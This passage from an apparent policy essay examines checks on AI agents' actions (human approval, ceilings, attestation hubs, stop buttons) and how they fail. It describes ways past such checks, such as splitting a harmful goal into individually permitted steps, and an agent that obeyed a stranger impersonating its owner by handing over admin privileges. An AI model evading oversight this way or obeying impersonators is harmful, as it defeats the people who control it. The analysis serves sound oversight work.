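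The difficult part is assigning v(a). For actions without a price, such as suspending an account, the organisation must invent a severity score, and it will naturally think first of its own losses. Cancelling a stranger's reservation costs the agent's user nothing, so it would have scored zero and passed a ceiling set in euros.

### Who can run each check

The provider or deployer can add a check before an action leaves the agent's software, but only the institution receiving the action can add one where it arrives.

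| Check | Before the action leaves | Where it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The deployer asks its user or an employee | The institution asks the person whose record will change |
| Inventory | The provider lists what the agent may do | The institution lists which requests its software accepts |
| Ceiling | The deployer limits its own agent | The institution limits each account, whoever is using it |
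| Attestation | The deployer withholds credentials until the proof is complete | The institution refuses requests that lack proof |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working check on the deployer's side, in a system where agents help scientists run large computations. Agents may read logs freely and edit files in the user's project folders. They must ask before submitting a computation, and also before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a file there might change the agent's own permissions. The software has an "autopilot" setting that skips these requests, but the developers have not enabled it for any class of action.

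Companies can reserve human approval for fewer, more serious actions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives the examples of permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. If nobody answers the request for approval, the action is canceled or stays on hold.

An approval can also go out of date. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several ways this happens: evidence expires, somebody replaces the policy, or the agent changes the action after a person has approved it. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, therefore check approvals again at the moment of dispatch. They replayed 42 scripted cases, and in 15 of them a later change invalidated the approval. Their system held back 14 of those actions and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system did not recheck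 approvals, so it was bound to miss all 15. Some of the authors work for a company that sells this kind of control. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it provides little evidence of how often approvals go out of date in real offices.

The gym cannot rely on these checks, however good they are, because it does not know whether a visiting agent has any, and a private user like Bird can switch them off. A check in the gym's own software applies to every request, including one from an agent with no safeguards or a person typing. But the gym does not know what the user wanted, so if Marta asks for Thursday's class and her assistant books Tuesday's, only a check on her side could catch the mistake.

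### The cost, and who bears it

Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several attestations takes time and engineering work, and he does not recommend it for high-volume routine operations. Refusing by default also blocks legitimate requests when a service is down. If a prescription needs three services, each available 99.5% of the time, all three will be available about 98.5% of the time (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995), assuming they fail independently, so about 15 in every 1,000 legitimate requests would fail. That may be acceptable for opioids if a doctor can take over, but probably not for gym bookings.

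Some of the delay is avoidable. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes preparing a short-lived, single-use approval while the agent is waiting to act, which leaves only a small check for the last moment. This suits a report with a fixed release time. If the action is urgent from the start, the preparation may add to the wait.

A small institution could not run a hub, but for most purposes it would not need one. The gym's software already had a record of whose reservation it was. If a supplier spent €60,000 on better checks and served 3,000 gyms, the cost would be €20 per gym. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, suggests another measure that needs no outside evidence, which is to delay when selected actions become irreversible. The careers portal in Lyon could keep deleted profiles recoverable for 30 days and email the graduates, so that any who had not asked to leave could tell the university in time.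 Perez would make exceptions where delay is dangerous. Delay can also be wasteful. If a member cancels ten minutes before a class and the software waits for confirmation, the place may go unused.

A fair objection is that these checks make victims pay for other people's agents. Bird benefited from his assistant and Anthropic gained a customer, but the gym would have to pay for better software. Once a check becomes common, a court may also consider an institution careless for not having it and reduce its compensation, as in the California example where a jury found the university 20% at fault.

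Still, the gym needed the ownership check before agents existed, because a person could have exploited the same flaw. It is reasonable to expect an institution to check requests against its own records, but much less reasonable to expect a volunteer project or a police tip line to build defences against submissions that no record can verify. The attestation model requires the agent to collect the evidence, but the institution still has to write the rules and deal with people whose requests it has wrongly refused.

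### Ways past the check

An agent can reach a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted. Suppose a patient's assistant obtains opioid prescriptions from four clinics. Each clinic's hub finds an adult patient, a registered doctor and no interaction with the drugs in its own records, so it approves the request, yet the combined amount could be fatal. US states run databases that let a doctor see controlled drugs dispensed on other doctors' prescriptions, and a hub could require an attestation from one of those. This check works because someone has already recognised the pattern and paid for a shared record, but nobody keeps such a record for waiting lists.

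Monitoring an agent's sequence of actions may help where checks on single actions fail. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But the monitor needs access to those steps, and an institution can observe only the ones that reach its own systems.

A hub also enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. The example rule excludes every patient under 18, though doctors regularly prescribe controlled stimulants to children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The rule does not check whether the drug suits the illness, so an agent with the wrong diagnosis could pass.

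False attestations are harder to notice. The hub can verify that the DEA-licence service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. The service would sign a false statement if its register were out of date, and a thief with its key could do the same. A true statement can also become false before it expires. If the DEA revokes a registration at 12:03, a statement valid until 12:05 will still pass. Shorter expiry times reduce this risk but force agents to collect evidence more often.

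### Harm without an action

A check on actions cannot stop a harmful statement if nobody treats the statement as an action. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and flew. The airline refused his claim, but later had to compensate him.

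British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024 that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline argued that customers could find the correct policy elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason they should have to check one part of the site against another.

The chatbot had not issued a ticket or a refund. Moffatt bought the ticket himself with a valid payment, so a check at that point would have found nothing wrong. The airline applied its policy correctly when it later checked his refund claim, and he lost the money as a result.

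Aldridge and Krawciw use the ruling as a case study, and as evidence for ceilings they cite incidents in which a chatbot committed its company to something. A ceiling on refunds would not have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot did not try to pay a refund. The airline could have treated a promise about money as an action and made the chatbot quote the official policy instead of composing an answer. That would work for fares, which have an authoritative text, but not for the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because no independent source can confirm what an anonymous witness saw.

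### Stopping an agent that is already acting

When a check fails, somebody may still be able to interrupt the agent. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control for the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The deployer must also stop using the system, at least temporarily, if it has reason to think following the provider's instructions may create a risk. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button. The Act doesn't give outside institutions access to it either, and it probably wouldn't require a booking assistant like Bird's to have a stop button.

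Pressing a stop button might not fully stop an agent. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt one: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. If the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent may try another.

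Perez also had two language models classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped only 32 of the other 241, and companies, regulators and courts stopped most of the rest. Many of the incidents involved deepfakes or biased scoring, and only about a tenth involved agents, so the figures are weak evidence about an agent in somebody else's booking system. They do suggest that stopping a system usually depends on an organisation with both the power and a reason to act.

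An outside institution has two realistic options. The first is to cut the agent off by closing its session, suspending the account or blocking its address. Hugging Face stopped its intruders in broadly this way. This is quick and needs nobody's permission, but it protects only the institution that does it. If the agent is using a member's account, cutting it off also locks out the member.

The second option is a court order. In 2000 eBay obtained a preliminary injunction against a company whose automated program kept getting past its blocks, on the ground that the program was interfering with eBay's servers. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held that such claims do not cover electronic messages that neither damage a computer nor impair its functioning. A single cancellation does neither, so a gym in California would probably have to rely on its contract with the member. In England, not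 knowing the owner is less of an obstacle, because the High Court has granted an injunction against "persons unknown" to stop them distributing a woman's stolen photographs. But even an urgent order takes far longer than a cancellation, so it can prevent only later cancellations.

Giving every institution a way to stop any agent would create a new danger. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A competitor could exploit an open stop signal in the same way. It would be safer to let a verified institution send an agent's identifier to the provider, which would pause that session for an hour while someone checked what the agent was doing.
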